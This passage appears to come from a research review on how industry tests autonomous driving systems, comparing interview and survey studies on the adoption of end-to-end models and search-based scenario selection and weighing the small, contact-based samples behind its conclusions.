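The new concern about end-to-end software is the best evidence of change. For *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed developers at ten companies. None worked on end-to-end systems, and participants said that industry preferred separate modules because end-to-end models could not handle complicated traffic. By 2026, the car maker's two highest-rated questions were about end-to-end systems.

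Surveys do not show the same shift. Of the 100 people in Lou and colleagues' survey, 31 worked on end-to-end systems, compared with 20 in the later survey by Liao and colleagues. More than half the respondents in each survey worked at research institutes, so neither is a good measure of what companies use.

The use of search methods may also have grown. In 2022, Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023). Very few described using search, and companies still selected most scenarios by hand. The car maker in the 2026 review used techniques similar to subset simulation, but one company isn't enough to show a trend.

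The 2026 samples are small and probably favour companies with links to researchers. The car maker was easy to reach and committed to the study, and seven of the nine interviewees came through existing contacts. The researchers relied on the experts' own accounts and did not observe any testing. A practice that one company in five uses would have a 13% chance of not coming up in nine interviews.

Doubts about realism were already common in 2022. Two engineers at one company were confident that a search would find many unsafe scenarios, but saw little use for the results until they could work out what the failures meant.
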